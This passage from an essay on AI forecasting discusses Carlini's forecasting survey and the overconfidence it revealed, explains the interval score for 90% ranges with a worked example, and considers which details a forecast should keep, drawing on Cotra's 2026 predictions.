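By this standard, Carlini's essay is partly vague, since "I wouldn't be surprised" could mean 5% or 40%. He is more exact when he asks people who believe in a fundamental limit to write down now which achievement would prove them wrong. If a sceptic proposes a set of simple tasks that they think no model will be able to do in the near future, Carlini gives about a 70% chance that models will do them within a year or two.

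Carlini also recorded other people's uncertainty with a set of roughly 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Half ask for a probability, and half ask for a range that the respondent is 90% sure will contain the answer. Respondents who sign up get an email every January until 2030 with their old answers and the results so far. Carlini wanted to replace claims such as "AIs can never reason" with claims that someone could refute, such as "An AI system will never beat a human at Go".

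*AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) reports that the respondents' overconfidence was visible before any of the answers were due. One question asked what share of the participants in a major programming contest the best AI would beat. Respondents were 90% sure of their ranges on average, but the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that no result could fall inside more than half of them. Carlini saw the same overconfidence on every question. Some respondents may have treated the range as a best guess with a typical error, as Yaniv and Foster's participants seem to have done.

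Anyone could have been certain of a correct answer to the programming question by giving a range from 0% to 100%. Rewarding people for having 90% of their ranges right doesn't solve this. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a post on LessWrong, points out that someone with ten questions could answer nine of them with "between 0 and ∞" and the last with an absurdly narrow range. Statisticians use a better rule, the interval score, which penalises both width and error. For a 90% range, it is

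score = width + 20 × distance by which the outcome falls outside the range

Lower scores are better. Here are three forecasts of the time horizon, in hours:

| 90% range | Score if the result is 48 | Score if the result is 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 56 | 16 | 1,496 |
| 20 to 100 | 80 | 680 |
| 5 to 400 | 395 | 395 |

The widest range scores worst if the result is 48 and best if it is 130. Over many questions, forecasters get the best average score by giving the range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the result. Wide margins of error therefore worsen the score when they are unnecessary and improve it when they are justified. "Dramatically longer" can't be scored because it doesn't specify a range.

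### How much detail to add

Forecasters should include a condition only if it changes how people would judge or use the forecast. Suppose the head of a software firm is deciding whether to take on trainees. A consultant tells her that by the end of 2027 a Californian company will use a new kind of memory to build a publicly available model that completes 48-hour programming tasks 80% of the time, and that her competitors will then lay off half their programmers.

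The forecast should keep the date, the length of the tasks and the success rate, because she would plan differently if any of them changed. It should also keep public availability, since she can't use a model that a company keeps to itself. The rules about tools and cheating belong in the written criteria even if she never reads them, because whether the forecast came true could depend on them. California and the new kind of memory should go. They make the story more vivid, but she would act the same way if a French company built the model by another method. The dismissals matter to her, but they should be a separate forecast, with a probability that assumes the model exists. Otherwise, if her competitors kept their staff, the consultant's whole forecast would be false even if he was right about the model.

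One task in Cotra's forecasts for 2026 was to write, from scratch, a mathematics or computer science paper good enough for a top journal or conference. In Planned Obsolescence, she reports that AI agents had since settled more than a dozen open questions, but that several people doubted the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, so she could have asked only for a proof. A journal editor expecting many AI-written papers would need the forecast to cover writing, but might not need it to specify top journals.
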